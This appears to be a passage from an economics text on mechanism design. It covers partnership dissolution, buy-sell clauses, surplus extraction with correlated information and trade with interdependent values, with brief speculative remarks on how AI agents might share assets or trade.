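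Σ [ ∫ (1 − F(u)) u dG(u) − ∫ F(u) u dG(u) ] ≥ 0

where the sum is over the partners, the first integral runs from v_i* to the highest possible value and the second from the lowest possible value to v_i*. The left side is the money that the worst-off types would together receive once everyone has a reason to be honest and the budget balances. These types expect to keep their shares on average, so they take part as long as they don't also have to pay. The condition is the expected-surplus test for Groves payments, with each partner's share as its outside option.

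In the uniform case, G(u) = u^(n−1), and each bracket equals

(n − 1) [ (1 − (v_i*)^n)/n − 1/(n + 1) ]

Adding these up, the condition becomes Σ (v_i*)^n ≤ n/(n + 1). Since v_i* is r_i^(1/(n−1)), the partners can dissolve efficiently exactly when

Σ r_i^(n/(n−1)) ≤ n/(n + 1)

The condition always holds when shares are equal, but it fails with a sole owner, however many potential buyers there are, because the left side is then 1. If all divisions of the asset are weighted equally, 58% of two-person partnerships meet the condition, as do 93% of four-person ones and 99% of six-person ones. The largest share one partner can hold while still meeting the condition rises more slowly, from 79% with two partners to 82% with 20 and 88% with 200.

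Some of the partners in this calculation may own nothing. Suppose two people each own half of an asset, two others own none, and any of the four could use all of it. The left side is then 0.794, just below the limit of 0.8, so efficient trade is possible. In the earlier markets where each trader wanted a single unit, even six buyers and six sellers fell slightly short of full efficiency.

Equal shares work for every distribution F, and Cramton and colleagues show that any division short of sole ownership works for some F. If the shares are too unequal for F, the partners have to accept less than full efficiency or sign earlier. *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (2016) gives a balanced, voluntary mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy. It achieves at least 63% of the highest possible expected value for any shares. That guarantee is weak for the uniform example,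 where leaving the asset with its first owner already achieves 75%. According to *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026), if the partners sign early and their values follow a common distribution, honesty can even be a dominant strategy without a subsidy, whatever the shares.

### The bidding game

Cramton and colleagues also designed a sealed-bid game that dissolves every partnership for which efficient dissolution is possible. The highest bidder takes the asset, and every partner pays its own bid minus the average of the others' bids. With two partners, the higher bidder pays the other the difference between their bids.

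In the uniform example with equal shares, each partner bids v²/2. To see why, suppose that the other partner does so. Its bid averages 1/6. A partner with value v who bids as if its value were x wins with probability x, and its expected payoff is

vx − x²/2 + 1/6

This is largest at x = v, where it equals v²/2 + 1/6. Keeping the half share would be worth v/2, so the partner's gain from playing is v²/2 − v/2 + 1/6. The gain is 1/6 for a partner with value 0 or 1 and reaches a minimum of 1/24 at v = 1/2, so every type wants to play.

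A partner can still regret taking part. If the two partners value the whole partnership at 0.9 and 0.8, they bid 0.405 and 0.32. The lower bidder then gives up a half share it values at 0.4 and receives only 0.085. The partners therefore have to be bound by the result once they have bid.

If the shares are unequal, the partner with the larger share needs compensation, because the bidding treats everyone as an equal owner. The partners make side payments before they bid, so the payments don't affect the bids. For two partners with uniformly distributed values, the one with the smaller share pays the other a quarter of the difference between their shares. With shares of 70% and 30%, the payment is 0.1, and the worst-off type on each side then expects to gain about 0.022. Without side payments, a partner with more than 57.7% might refuse to take part.

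The bidding rules can be set without knowing F, although the partners need to know it to choose their bids. The side payments depend on F. Cramton and colleagues call this dependence disappointing, since an outside designer probably knows F less well than the partners do.

They therefore also studied simpler auctions, in which the winner pays each of the other partners 1/n of a price between the two highest bids. With equal shares, these auctions are efficient for every F. The auctions also spread the money more evenly after the fact. If the price is the winner's own bid, partners with uniform values bid two thirds of their value, so in the example with values of 0.9 and 0.8 the losing partner receives 0.3. But without side payments, these auctions work only if the shares are nearly equal. In the uniform case, the largest share can be at most 57.7% with two partners, 5.54% with 20 and 0.511%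 with 200.

### When equal shares are not the best division

Equal shares are the safest choice when nobody knows in advance which partner is likely to value the asset more. Suppose instead that the first partner's value is uniform on [0, 1] and the second's is uniform on [0, 2]. Efficient dissolution is possible if the second partner owns between about 42% and 90%. A half share falls inside this range, but the surplus left after paying the rents is 1/24, compared with 1/12 if the second partner owns two thirds.

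Two thirds is the share at which both partners have the same worst-off type, a value of 2/3. Figueroa and Skreta (2012), in *Asymmetric partnerships*, show that efficient dissolution is possible whenever these types are equal. For two partners the reason is short. Suppose the partners use Groves payments, so that each receives the other's value of the outcome. With values v1 and v2, these payments cost max(v1, v2). Each partner also pays an entry fee equal to what the worst-off type v* would have gained in its place, and the two fees add up to

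max(v1, v*) + max(v*, v2) − v*

One of the two maxima is at least the higher of v1 and v2, and the other is at least v*, so the fees cover the payments in every case. A division with equal worst-off types always exists, but it can be very unequal. For example, if the second partner's value were uniform on [0, 9], that partner would own 90%.

*A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)* (Segal and Whinston, 2011) gives another method, which does not require finding the worst-off types. If anyone refuses to take part, the fallback is a lottery with the same odds as the efficient outcome. A participant could ignore its own type and report one drawn at random from the prior. It would then face the same odds as under the fallback, and lump-sum transfers can make its expected payment zero. Reporting honestly is at least as good as this random report,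 so everyone takes part. When payoffs are linear in shares, as they are here, fixed shares equal to the odds work as well as a lottery. In the example above, the first partner has the higher value a quarter of the time, so shares of 25% and 75% are enough.

The best division of ownership also depends on the designer's goals. Loertscher and Wasser (2019), in *Optimal structure and dissolution of partnerships*, consider a designer who cares about both revenue and efficiency. If the partners' values follow the same distribution, equal shares remain optimal however much revenue matters. If the distributions differ, giving full ownership to the partner who is likely to value the asset least can be optimal. They compare this with start-ups whose founders plan to sell to a large company that initially owns no share of the business.

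When a buyer and a seller cannot divide an asset, Segal and Whinston (2016), in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, recommend giving it to the party with the higher expected value, which minimises the subsidy needed for efficient trade. Giving one party ownership and the other an option to take the asset for a fixed price reduces the subsidy further. Courts treat some kinds of damage this way. With uniform values and an option price of 1/2, the subsidy falls from 1/6 to 1/24.

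But moderate rights do better than extreme ones only for some kinds of rights, such as shares. Segal and Whinston prove that if nobody supplies the subsidy, an option with a price close to 0 or 1 leads to lower gains than giving one party the asset outright, whatever the distributions of the two parties' values.

All of this assumes private values. If one partner's value depends on what another knows, efficient dissolution can be impossible even with equal shares, as a later section explains.

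### Two assets

Ownership can be divided by giving each party a different asset instead of a share in every asset. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two parties and two different assets. Each party privately knows how much it values each asset and the pair. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes if it is worth less.

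| | One party owns both | Each party owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Never efficient | Efficient for some distributions |
| Substitutes | Efficient for some distributions | Never efficient |

Suppose two firms each own a patent. Neither patent alone is worth more than 1 to anyone, but each firm values the pair at between 3 and 4, so it is always efficient for one firm to own both. They can auction the pair between themselves, with the winner paying half its bid to the loser. Neither firm needs to bid below 3, so the loser receives at least 1.5 for a patent worth at most 1 to it. The gain from combining the patents is easily large enough to cover the firms' information rents.

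This advantage disappears when the patents are substitutes. Each firm is then a likely seller of its own patent and a likely buyer of the other. The worst-off type values its own patent as highly as possible and the other at nothing, so no firm is in the position of a partner who expects neither to buy nor to sell. Figueroa and Skreta prove that efficiency is then impossible for every distribution in their model. Efficiency is possible for some distributions if the two assets are interchangeable, because a party's private information is then a single number and the worst-off type can have an intermediate value.

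The result for a sole owner of substitutes is the least robust of the four. It holds only if owning both assets can be worse than owning one, for example because each patent carries maintenance fees the owner can't escape. It fails if a party can discard an unwanted asset for free.

### The clauses that partners actually use

Few partnership agreements contain the bidding game. Lawyers usually recommend a *buy-sell clause*, also known as a shotgun clause or Texas shootout, under which one partner names a price and the other decides whether to buy or sell at that price. The clause best suits two partners with equal shares. *Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Buy-Sell Clauses* (de Frutos and Kittsteiner, 2006) cites data in which about 80% of joint ventures have two partners, and about two thirds of those have equal shares.

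If the partners know only their own values, the clause can give the asset to the partner who values it less. Suppose a proposer with value v and a half share names a price p for the whole asset, and the other partner chooses whether to buy or sell a half share at p/2. If values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the proposer does best to name p = v/2 + 1/4. A proposer with value 0.8 names 0.65, because it will probably be the buyer and wants a low price. If the other partner's value is 0.7, that partner buys, although the proposer values the asset more. Such mistakes happen in one case in eight, but they mostly involve similar values, so the clause still captures 15/16 of the gains from trade.

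The mistakes arise only when the wrong partner makes the offer. If both values are on the same side of the median, the partner whose value is closer to it should propose. De Frutos and Kittsteiner show that the partners can determine who proposes by bidding for the right to choose. The bids rise until one partner drops out, and that partner names the price and receives the final bid as compensation. Partners with extreme values gain the most from choosing, so the one closer to the median drops out first, and the asset goes to the partner who values it more.

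Real agreements seldom say which partner must propose the price. In one Canadian case, *Hotoyan v Jansezian*, two partners went to court over who had to do so. Comcast UK and Telewest, equal owners of a London cable franchise, instead negotiated an agreement that Comcast's side would name the price. In 1999 it named about £428 million, and Telewest bought at that price.

The clause does better in the laboratory than the theory predicts. In *Partnership dissolution mechanisms in the laboratory*, Kittsteiner, Ockenfels and Trhal (2012) found it slightly more efficient than an auction in which the winner pays their own bid. Many subjects named their true value as the price, which doesn't maximize the proposer's expected payoff but always gives the asset to the partner who values it more.

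These subjects had to use the clause, but owners avoid it when its use is voluntary. Brooks, Landeo and Spier (2010), in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?*, studied partnerships where the asset is worth the same to both owners, but running it alone is more efficient than running it together. In both the model and the experiments, owners preferred plain offers to buy or to sell, and some negotiations failed. In a similar setting, Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships*, found unequal and inefficient outcomes when the agreement didn't assign the role of proposer. An agreement with this clause should therefore specify when it applies and how the partners pick the proposer.

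The clause can also distort what partners invest beforehand. *Partnership Dissolution, Complementarity, and Investment Incentives* (Li and Wolfstetter, 2004) models two partners with complementary skills who invest together, after which one may find an opportunity that makes leaving attractive. That partner can buy the other out for half of what the firm would be worth to the other alone, a price that leaves out what the other loses when their skills no longer combine. The partners may then invest too little and split up too often, or they may overinvest so much that they split up only when they should. In one example of overinvestment, the partners choose 4 when the efficient level is 2.5. Giving the other partner a veto may restore efficiency.

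### How AI agents could come to share ownership

The conditions above suggest which assets would suit AI agents or their principals, though this is inferred from the theory, not from trials with agents. A block of computing time that two companies reserve together fits well, because each can use its share of the hours if their agents fail to agree. Data fits less well, because both parties can usually hold a copy, and the efficient outcome is then for both to use it. With data, the mechanism would apply only to an exclusive right, such as a licence to be the sole user. In every case, the co-owner must be able to enforce its share. An agent that controls the server and can lock the other out is in effect the sole owner, even if the contract says ownership is shared.

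A contested resource that nobody owns yet is the easiest case, because no one has to give anything up. Cramton and colleagues began with the US Federal Communications Commission's plan to allocate mobile-telephone licences by lottery, which in effect gave each of n applicants a 1/n share. They argued that the applicants would do better to pool their chances and play the bidding game, because a lottery creates a sole owner, who then can't resell efficiently. If several agents request a scarce slot, a platform could likewise give each an equal share and let them bid. As with rebates, an agent that applied under several names would collect several shares.

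The shares have to be set before the agents learn their values. This could be done by the platform, by a common principal or in the contract under which the principals bought the asset. Whoever sets the shares may also want to encourage investment. *Property Rights* (Muir and a co-author, 2023) finds that when an agent can invest in making a resource more valuable to itself, the rights that best encourage this typically give it less than full control.

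Persuading an existing sole owner to share ownership is harder. If the owner already knows what the asset is worth to them, selling half of it is itself a trade under private information. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to the whole sequence, from the sale of the half to the final bids, so splitting the deal into steps doesn't help.

An owner who doesn't yet know its value has a good reason to sell. In the uniform example, half the asset is worth 1/4 on average to either party. If the buyer pays 1/4 for it, and the two play the bidding game once they know their values, the buyer pays in total

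1/4 + (b² − s²)/2

which is exactly the balanced payment under the expected-externality mechanism. The parties end up with the same outcome and the same money as under the early contract, but they depend less on a court, because the half share has already changed hands and every type expects to gain at least 1/24 by going on to bid.

The agents would still need a way to enforce the result of the bidding, such as a program that holds the title and the money, because the loser may receive far less than its half was worth.

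## Correlated information and full surplus extraction

Shared ownership reduces the rents that make honesty worthwhile. If the buyer's and seller's values are correlated, bets can also reduce these rents, even when one party owns the whole good, both already know their values and they meet only once. Crémer and McLean (1988) showed in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* that an auctioneer can use such bets to earn as much on average as if it knew every bidder's value, which economists call *full surplus extraction*. The same bets can support efficient trade that leaves the gains with the traders, but someone has to take the other side.

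### A bet that only a liar expects to lose

Suppose each party's type is high or low with equal probability, and the other party's type matches its own with probability (1 + ρ)/2. The types are independent if ρ is 0 and always match if ρ is 1. A party that reports a low type must bet on the other party's report. It wins k(1 − ρ) if the other party also reports low, and loses k(1 + ρ) if the other party reports high.

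An honest participant wins with probability (1 + ρ)/2, so the bet is worth zero on average. A participant with a high type who reports low wins with probability (1 − ρ)/2 and expects

k(1 − ρ)²/2 − k(1 + ρ)²/2 = −2ρk

For the bet to cost a liar R, k must therefore be R/(2ρ). If ρ is 0.01, that is 50 times R.

Now suppose the buyer's value is 1 or 5 and the seller's is 0 or 4, with each trader's two values equally likely. Trade is efficient unless the buyer's value is 1 and the seller's is 4. Suppose the price is 1 if the buyer's value is 1 and the seller's is 0, 2.5 if they are 5 and 0, and 4 if they are 5 and 4. Nobody loses at these prices, but if the values are independent, a buyer with value 5 expects to gain 1.75 by being honest and 2 by claiming 1. Different payments wouldn't help, because keeping both traders honest under efficient trade requires rents totaling 2 on average, and trade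 produces average gains of only 1.75.

If ρ is 0.01, the buyer with value 5 still gains 0.24 by claiming 1. A bet can remove this incentive to lie. A buyer who reports 1 wins 11.8 if the seller reports 0 and loses 12 if the seller reports 4. A seller who reports 4 takes the mirror image of this bet, and an outsider takes the other side of both. Honest reporting is then optimal, every type is willing to take part, and the outsider breaks even on average. The outsider is a *budget breaker*, a third party without private information who covers deficits and absorbs surpluses.

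### When the designer keeps the gains

The outsider could instead take all the gains from trade. It uses Groves payments, which give each party the whole gains from trade, and charges each a fee that depends only on the other's report. If ρ is 0.5, the buyer's fee is 0.125 when the seller reports 0 and 2.625 when the seller reports 4. A buyer with value 1 then expects to pay 0.75 in fees and a buyer with value 5 expects to pay 2, which is what each expects to gain from the Groves payments. With matching fees for the seller, the outsider collects twice the gains from trade on average, so it can cover the Groves deficit and keep the rest.

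Extraction needs much larger sums than efficient trade does, and both grow without limit as the correlation weakens.

| ρ | Average gains from trade | Largest loss on the bet that makes trade efficient | Buyer's fee under full extraction, if the seller reports 4 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.74 | 12.0 | 125.5 or −122.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.71 | 2.0 | 25.5 or −22.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.68 | 0.7 | 12.9 or −9.6 |
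| 0.2 | 1.60 | 0 | 6.6 or −3.4 |

### Which beliefs allow extraction

The fees in the table keep honesty a dominant strategy because a participant's report doesn't affect its own fee. The same fee schedule must therefore work for all of a participant's types. This is possible for all values if the types' beliefs are linearly independent, meaning that no type's beliefs are a weighted sum of the other types' beliefs, even with negative weights. Linear independence requires at least as many possible reports by the other participants as the participant has types.

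If honesty only has to be Bayesian incentive compatible, each type can have its own bet. Full surplus extraction is then possible if no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the other types' beliefs, a condition called *convex independence*. If one type's beliefs were such an average, its expected result from any bet would be the same average of the other types' expected results, so a bet that was fair for this type could not be costly for all the others. Four types facing three possible reports cannot have linearly independent beliefs, but they can satisfy convex independence. According to *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019), almost all beliefs satisfy it if there are at least as many possible reports as types.

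Full extraction can succeed for particular values even when these conditions fail. Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo (2016), in *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation*, study one bidder whose value is correlated with an outside signal. Suppose three types assign the signal probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so that the middle type's belief is the average of the other two. Their result implies that a Bayesian mechanism can extract the full surplus if the middle type's value is at least the average of the other two types' values. A dominant-strategy mechanism can do so only if it is exactly the average. In one family of examples with n types, the Bayesian mechanism earns at least (n + 1)/4 times as much as the dominant-strategy mechanism.

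McAfee and Reny extended the result to continuous values in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (1992). A designer can take all but an arbitrarily small part of the rents, whatever the rents are, if and only if no type's probability density for the other's value is a weighted average of other types' densities. Correlated values can fail this condition. For example, if a buyer with value t between 0 and 1 assigns the seller's value s the density 1 + (2s − 1)t, a higher t makes a higher s more likely, but every such density is a weighted average of those for t = 0 and t = 1.

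When both traders' beliefs meet the condition, a budget breaker can run efficient trade and collect nearly all the gains. McAfee and Reny also give conditions under which an efficient mechanism gives all the gains to the seller. One is that the seller's value is more likely to be high when the buyer's value is higher. McAfee (2007) explains in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that this mechanism makes the buyer's payment depend on the seller's information and works in some cases where participation fees don't.

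### Two parties without an outsider

If the seller took the other side of the buyer's bet in the example with ρ = 0.01, the buyer would pay the seller 12 whenever the seller reported 4 and the buyer reported 1. A seller with value 0 would then have a reason to report 4. Two parties who must balance their budget can therefore use correlation only in limited ways.

In the example, a balanced mechanism can make trade efficient and voluntary if and only if ρ is at least 0.2. The three prices are then enough without any bet. A buyer with value 5 who claims a value of 1 misses the trade when the seller's value is 4, and this is likely enough to deter the lie. A budget breaker makes efficient trade possible for any ρ except 0.

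The participation constraint causes the failure here. In *Incentives and the Existence of Pareto-Optimal Revelation Mechanisms* (1990), d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet drop that constraint and prove that when each participant has two possible types, there is always an efficient, balanced mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy. In the example, the buyer could pay 2.5 whenever they trade and nothing otherwise, but a buyer with value 1 would then lose 1.5 on every purchase.

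With more types, two parties may have no efficient, balanced mechanism even if they can't refuse to take part. The 1990 paper starts from a problem in which each participant has three possible preferences and no balanced dominant-strategy mechanism is efficient. It then gives each participant almost exact knowledge of the other's preferences. Honesty must then be optimal against nearly every report separately, as in a dominant-strategy mechanism. Twelve of the resulting conditions compare payments in a cycle. Adding these conditions cancels the payments and leaves the requirement that 0 be at least 1. The contradiction remains when the beliefs change slightly, so the failure occurs for a range of beliefs.

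### What a third participant adds

Detecting that someone has lied is easier than finding out who. In a setting from Daniil Larionov's dissertation, any two honest reports together reveal the state of the world. With three agents, the designer can fine all of them when their reports conflict, without identifying the liar. But if the money has to stay within the group, the designer must also identify an agent who could not have caused the conflict and give the money to that agent.

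Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, turn this into a condition called *identifiability*. It requires that, whenever the reports follow a different pattern from the prior, there is at least one participant and one of its possible reports for which no lie by that participant alone could have produced the pattern that accompanies the report. The designer can then pay that participant from the losses of those who might have lied. They prove that identifiability and Crémer and McLean's condition together allow efficient, voluntary and balanced mechanisms for any preferences. The designer can then also divide the expected gains among the participants in any way. If either condition fails, some preferences make an efficient, voluntary and balanced mechanism impossible.

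Identifiability always fails for two participants with equal numbers of types. With three or more participants, it holds for nearly all priors if no participant has more types than there are combinations of the others' types. The exception is three participants with two types each, where it holds for about 88% of priors drawn at random.

Kosenok and Severinov's main trading example has two buyers and two sellers, each with two types. With independent values, efficient trade can require a subsidy. Shifting a little probability from the case with the smallest gains from trade to the case with the largest removes that requirement. As with the two-party bet, a smaller shift would require larger payments.

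The third participant can't simply act as banker for the other two if its type is correlated with theirs, because some of its types would expect to lose on the bets and would refuse to take part. A banker without private information doesn't have this problem.

Correlation can also support decisions that harm the participants. d'Aspremont and colleagues showed in 2003 that, for nearly all beliefs among three or more people, a planner can use balanced bets to carry out any decision rule, even an inefficient one. To make the bets large enough, the planner only has to know the most that anyone could gain by lying. When types are independent, a planner can't carry out every decision rule this way.

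### Limited funds and aversion to risk

Under Crémer and McLean's theorem, any correlation, however small, is enough to eliminate every rent. *Mechanism Design with Private Communication* describes this jump between no correlation and a slight one as a common criticism. The jump depends on unlimited stakes. If a participant can lose at most L, a fair bet costs a liar at most 2ρL/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.01 and L = 1, that is about 0.02, less than a tenth of what the trading example needs.

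Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, credits Jacques Robert with showing that full extraction fails if bidders have limited liability or are risk-averse. A risk-averse participant wants compensation even for a fair bet. For moderate stakes, this compensation grows roughly with the square of the stake, so halving ρ, which doubles the stake, roughly quadruples the compensation.

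Large stakes don't fully explain why sellers avoid these auctions. Crémer told Amarante that he would not use one himself, and that sellers use ordinary auctions even when correlation is high and the bets could be small. Amarante's explanation is that ordinary auctions base payments on bids alone. Bidders with the same value can hold different beliefs, and the seller can't detect the difference from their bids. The extraction mechanism also needs bidders to choose a bet.

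### How common are types that share beliefs?

A bet can separate two types only if they assign different probabilities to its outcomes. Suppose buyers with values 5 and 6 hold the same beliefs about the seller. They expect the same result from every bet, so any terms that the buyer with value 5 accepts leave the buyer with value 6 with a rent. Zvika Neeman pointed out in 2004 that full extraction therefore requires a participant's beliefs to reveal that participant's value.

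Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that this requirement usually fails. They consider families of priors that include all mixtures of their members. If one prior in the family has types with the same beliefs but different values, then so does nearly every mixture, because nearly every mixture gives that prior some weight. Crémer and McLean's result avoids this because it fixes the number of types, and a mixture of priors with a fixed number of types can have more types than that.

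Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017), in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction*, reach the opposite conclusion using a different notion of what is typical. With a continuum of types, arbitrarily small changes to the types' beliefs are enough to make nearly full extraction possible. But bets that rely on tiny differences in belief need enormous stakes, so this result offers little practical help. Gizatulina and Hellwig consider full extraction unlikely in practice because the designer does not know what participants believe.

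Extraction is easier when some participants always report truthfully, whatever their incentives. *Surplus Extraction with Behavioral Types* (Pastrian, 2021) shows that convex independence then has to hold only among the strategic types. An honest type's beliefs also must not be an average of the strategic types' beliefs, because a strategic type could otherwise profit by choosing the contract meant for the honest type. But two honest types can share beliefs, because neither would imitate the other.

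### What the designer and the participants can learn

The designer has to know ρ precisely. Suppose the designer sets the bet in the trading example for a ρ of 0.01, but the true ρ is 0.005. An honest buyer with value 1 then expects to lose about 0.06 and refuses to take part. Estimating ρ from 10,000 past pairs gives a standard error of about 0.01, as large as the correlation itself. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a million pairs.

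In *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018) study a designer who knows only that each type's beliefs lie in some set. They show that full extraction is possible if convex independence holds for every selection of beliefs from these sets. With such limited knowledge, full extraction is neither typically possible nor typically impossible. Albert and colleagues had earlier found that even slight uncertainty about a bidder's beliefs can leave the best mechanism no better than a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Brooks and Du (2021) add that the mechanism may be too complicated for bidders to use.

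A designer who doesn't know the prior can sometimes use data instead. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) describes a mechanism by Hu Fu and colleagues that uses public samples to extract the full surplus, whichever distribution on a list of candidates is the true one. But if the designer keeps using one mechanism, participants can also learn about the underlying state by observing their outcomes. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2025) finds that, with private values, correlation-based extraction then fails and the designer does best to reveal the state.

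The bets also work only if participants report before learning the information that settles them. In an example from *Randomly Wrong Signals* (2025), a seller has a machine-learning prediction of whether a buyer's value is 1 or 2. The seller can use bets on the prediction to collect almost the buyer's entire value, but it must keep the prediction hidden until the buyer has reported.

Participants therefore have a strong incentive to investigate. In the trading example with ρ at 0.01, a buyer who secretly learned the seller's value could accept the bet only when sure to win, which would be worth about 5.5 on average, more than three times the gains from trade. A participant can also change its own type. Obara (2003), in *The Full Surplus Extraction Theorem with Hidden Actions*, lets agents take unobserved actions that affect the distribution of their types, and finds the condition on information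 under which full extraction remains possible.

### Copies of the same model

The mechanism's conditions suggest when AI agents could use such bets, though this inference doesn't come from tests of actual agents. Shared weights alone don't make agents' values correlated, because an agent's type is what the trade is worth to its principal, and two copies of one model can act for principals with unrelated needs.

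The types would be correlated if they depended on the model's abilities. Suppose a buyer's agent can do a coding task itself or pay a seller's agent to do it. If both run on the same model, a task that is costly for one is probably costly for the other. The seller's cost then rises with the cost the buyer would save, the kind of correlation that helped in the two-party example. But agents that are more alike gain less from trading. In that example, the average gains fall from 1.75 to 1 as ρ rises from 0 to 1.

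Shared training data can also lead agents to make similar errors when they estimate what a good is worth. This correlation helps only if an agent can use its own estimate to infer something about the other's that they don't both already know. If the buyer would also revise its estimate after seeing the seller's, their values are interdependent, which causes further problems.

Copies of the same model may also predict each other too well for the bets to work. A buyer's agent that obtained the seller's instructions and data could run its own copy on them, work out the seller's report and win the bet. The agents' inputs must therefore stay private, even if their weights are the same. An agent trained to always report honestly would resemble Pastrian's honest types, so a designer who knew this could take its principal's whole surplus.

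The developer or a trading platform is most likely to know the correlation. A developer could run thousands of pairs of copies on sample tasks far more easily than an auctioneer could observe thousands of similar sales. The estimate would still depend on the tasks, prompts and tools, and might not survive a model update. The principals would also have to trust the estimate, even though whoever knows the correlation could use it to take their gains.

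Agents without assets can't cover the stakes, so their principals would have to deposit 12 for a trade that yields 1.74 on average. A platform could act as the budget breaker and spread its risk. Over 10,000 independent trades, its average gain or loss would typically be about 0.15 per trade. But an update that changed ρ for every pair at once would create losses that wouldn't average out, and two copies could coordinate their reports to win bets against the platform.

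## Values that depend on what the other party knows

In the mechanisms so far, each party could value the good without knowing what the other knew. Values are *interdependent* if one participant's value depends on what another participant knows. Kunimoto and Zhang (2019), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, use a simple example from a textbook by Myerson. A seller knows whether a good is of high or low quality, and the buyer knows only that the chance of high quality is 20%. The good could be a used car, for example. A high-quality car is worth 40 to the seller and 50 to the buyer, and a low-quality car is worth 20 to the seller and 30 to the buyer.

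Trade always creates a gain of 10, and both parties know this. But if the car always changes hands, the seller must receive the same price for either quality, because otherwise the seller would claim whichever quality brought the higher price. The seller of a good car won't accept less than 40, but a car of unknown quality is worth only 34 to the buyer on average, so efficient trade needs a subsidy of 6. George Akerlof described this "lemons" problem in 1970. With private values, trade was easy when it was certain to create a gain. An early version of Fieseler, Kittsteiner and Moldovanu's *Partnerships, Lemons and Efficient Trade* points out that a certain gain may not be enough when values are interdependent.

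Without a subsidy, the best the parties can do is trade a bad car every time at about 31.4 and a good car four times in seven at 40. The risk of not selling deters the owner of a bad car from claiming it is good. This arrangement captures 91% of the gains from trade.

Ordinary Groves payments fail to make the seller report honestly, even with a subsidy. The seller receives the buyer's value of the car, which the mechanism now calculates from the seller's own report. The owner of a bad car therefore gets 30 for admitting it is bad and 50 for calling it good.

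### When each party's information is a single number

Eric Maskin in 1992, and Partha Dasgupta and Maskin in 1998, found when auctions with interdependent values can still be efficient. Their solution also works for a buyer and a seller. Suppose the seller observes a signal s and the buyer a signal b, independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The good is worth s + γb to the seller and b + γs to the buyer, where γ measures how much each signal matters to the other party. If γ is below 1, trade is efficient exactly when b exceeds s.

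When they trade, the buyer pays what the good would be worth to them if their signal were the lowest at which trade still happens. That signal is s, so the buyer pays (1 + γ)s, which their own report can't change. The seller likewise receives (1 + γ)b. If γ is 1/2, s is 0.2 and b is 0.7, the buyer pays 0.3 for a good worth 0.8 to them, and the seller receives 1.05 for a good worth 0.55 to them. Each gains b − s, so each wants to trade exactly when trade is efficient.

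This requires *single crossing*, meaning that a participant's signal affects its own value more than it affects the others'. Single crossing fails if, for example, a car is worth w to an informed seller and 2w − 0.5 to the buyer, with w between 0 and 1. The car should change hands only if w is above 0.5, but an owner with w = 0.1 would be even more willing to accept any offer that an owner with w = 0.9 would accept. *Partnership Dissolution with Interdependent Values* (Jehiel and Pauzner, 2004) proves that when single crossing fails in such cases, no payments lead to efficient trade, even with a subsidy.

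*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) extends the condition to decisions with many possible outcomes. Ranking the outcomes by how much a participant's signal adds to that participant's payoff must give the same order as ranking them by how much the signal adds to everyone's total payoff. The payments used in the paper don't depend on how the signals are distributed, and the signals may be correlated.

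Honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. If a seller with signal 0.2 claims 0.6, an honest buyer with signal 0.7 pays 0.9 for a good worth 0.8 to them. The mechanism is only *ex post incentive compatible*, which means honesty is best whatever signals the others have, provided they report them honestly. Chung and Ely (2019) note that earlier work had not shown such extensions of the Groves mechanism to be as robust as the original.

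### The subsidy and the best division of ownership

These payments also run a larger deficit. The subsidy averages (1 + γ)/6, while the gains from trade average (1 − γ)/6. With γ at 1/2, the subsidy is three times the gains. No other efficient, voluntary mechanism needs a smaller subsidy, because the information rents are the same as with private values but the gains from trade that fund them are smaller.

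Fieseler, Kittsteiner and Moldovanu (2003), in *Partnerships, lemons, and efficient trade*, analyse this effect for any division of ownership. Efficient trade is harder than with private values if information that raises one party's value also raises the other's, and easier if it lowers the other's. The second case might arise between two firms if evidence that a factory suits one firm's technology suggests that it doesn't suit the other's. The table applies this to the linear example. Its last column treats the two parties as partners and gives the largest share one can own that still lets them dissolve the partnership efficiently without a subsidy.

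| γ | Gains from trade | Smallest subsidy for a sole owner | Share of gains in the second best for a sole owner | Largest share for efficient dissolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 97% | 91% |
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 84% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.208 | 71% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.292 | 22% | none |

Equal ownership therefore no longer allows efficient trade without a subsidy once γ exceeds 1/2. It still minimises the subsidy because the partners have identical distributions. Loertscher and Wasser show that equal shares are optimal for such partners, including when values are interdependent.

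Jehiel and Pauzner show that sharing ownership can fail to help at all if only one partner is informed. Suppose a start-up is worth w to its inventor, who knows w, and 0.3 + w/2 to a venture fund that knows only that w is uniform on [0, 1]. The inventor should own the firm if w is above 0.6. For this to happen, the inventor must be able to buy or sell shares at a price that values the whole firm at 0.6. The fund loses either way, because the firm is worth 0.7 to it on average when the inventor buys and only 0.45 when the inventor sells. Its expected loss is 0.04 if it starts as sole owner, 0.09 if the inventor does, and 0.065 if each owns half. The partners may therefore do better to give one of them full ownership before the inventor learns w. If the firm's value to the fund fell as w rose, efficient trade would be possible however the shares were divided.

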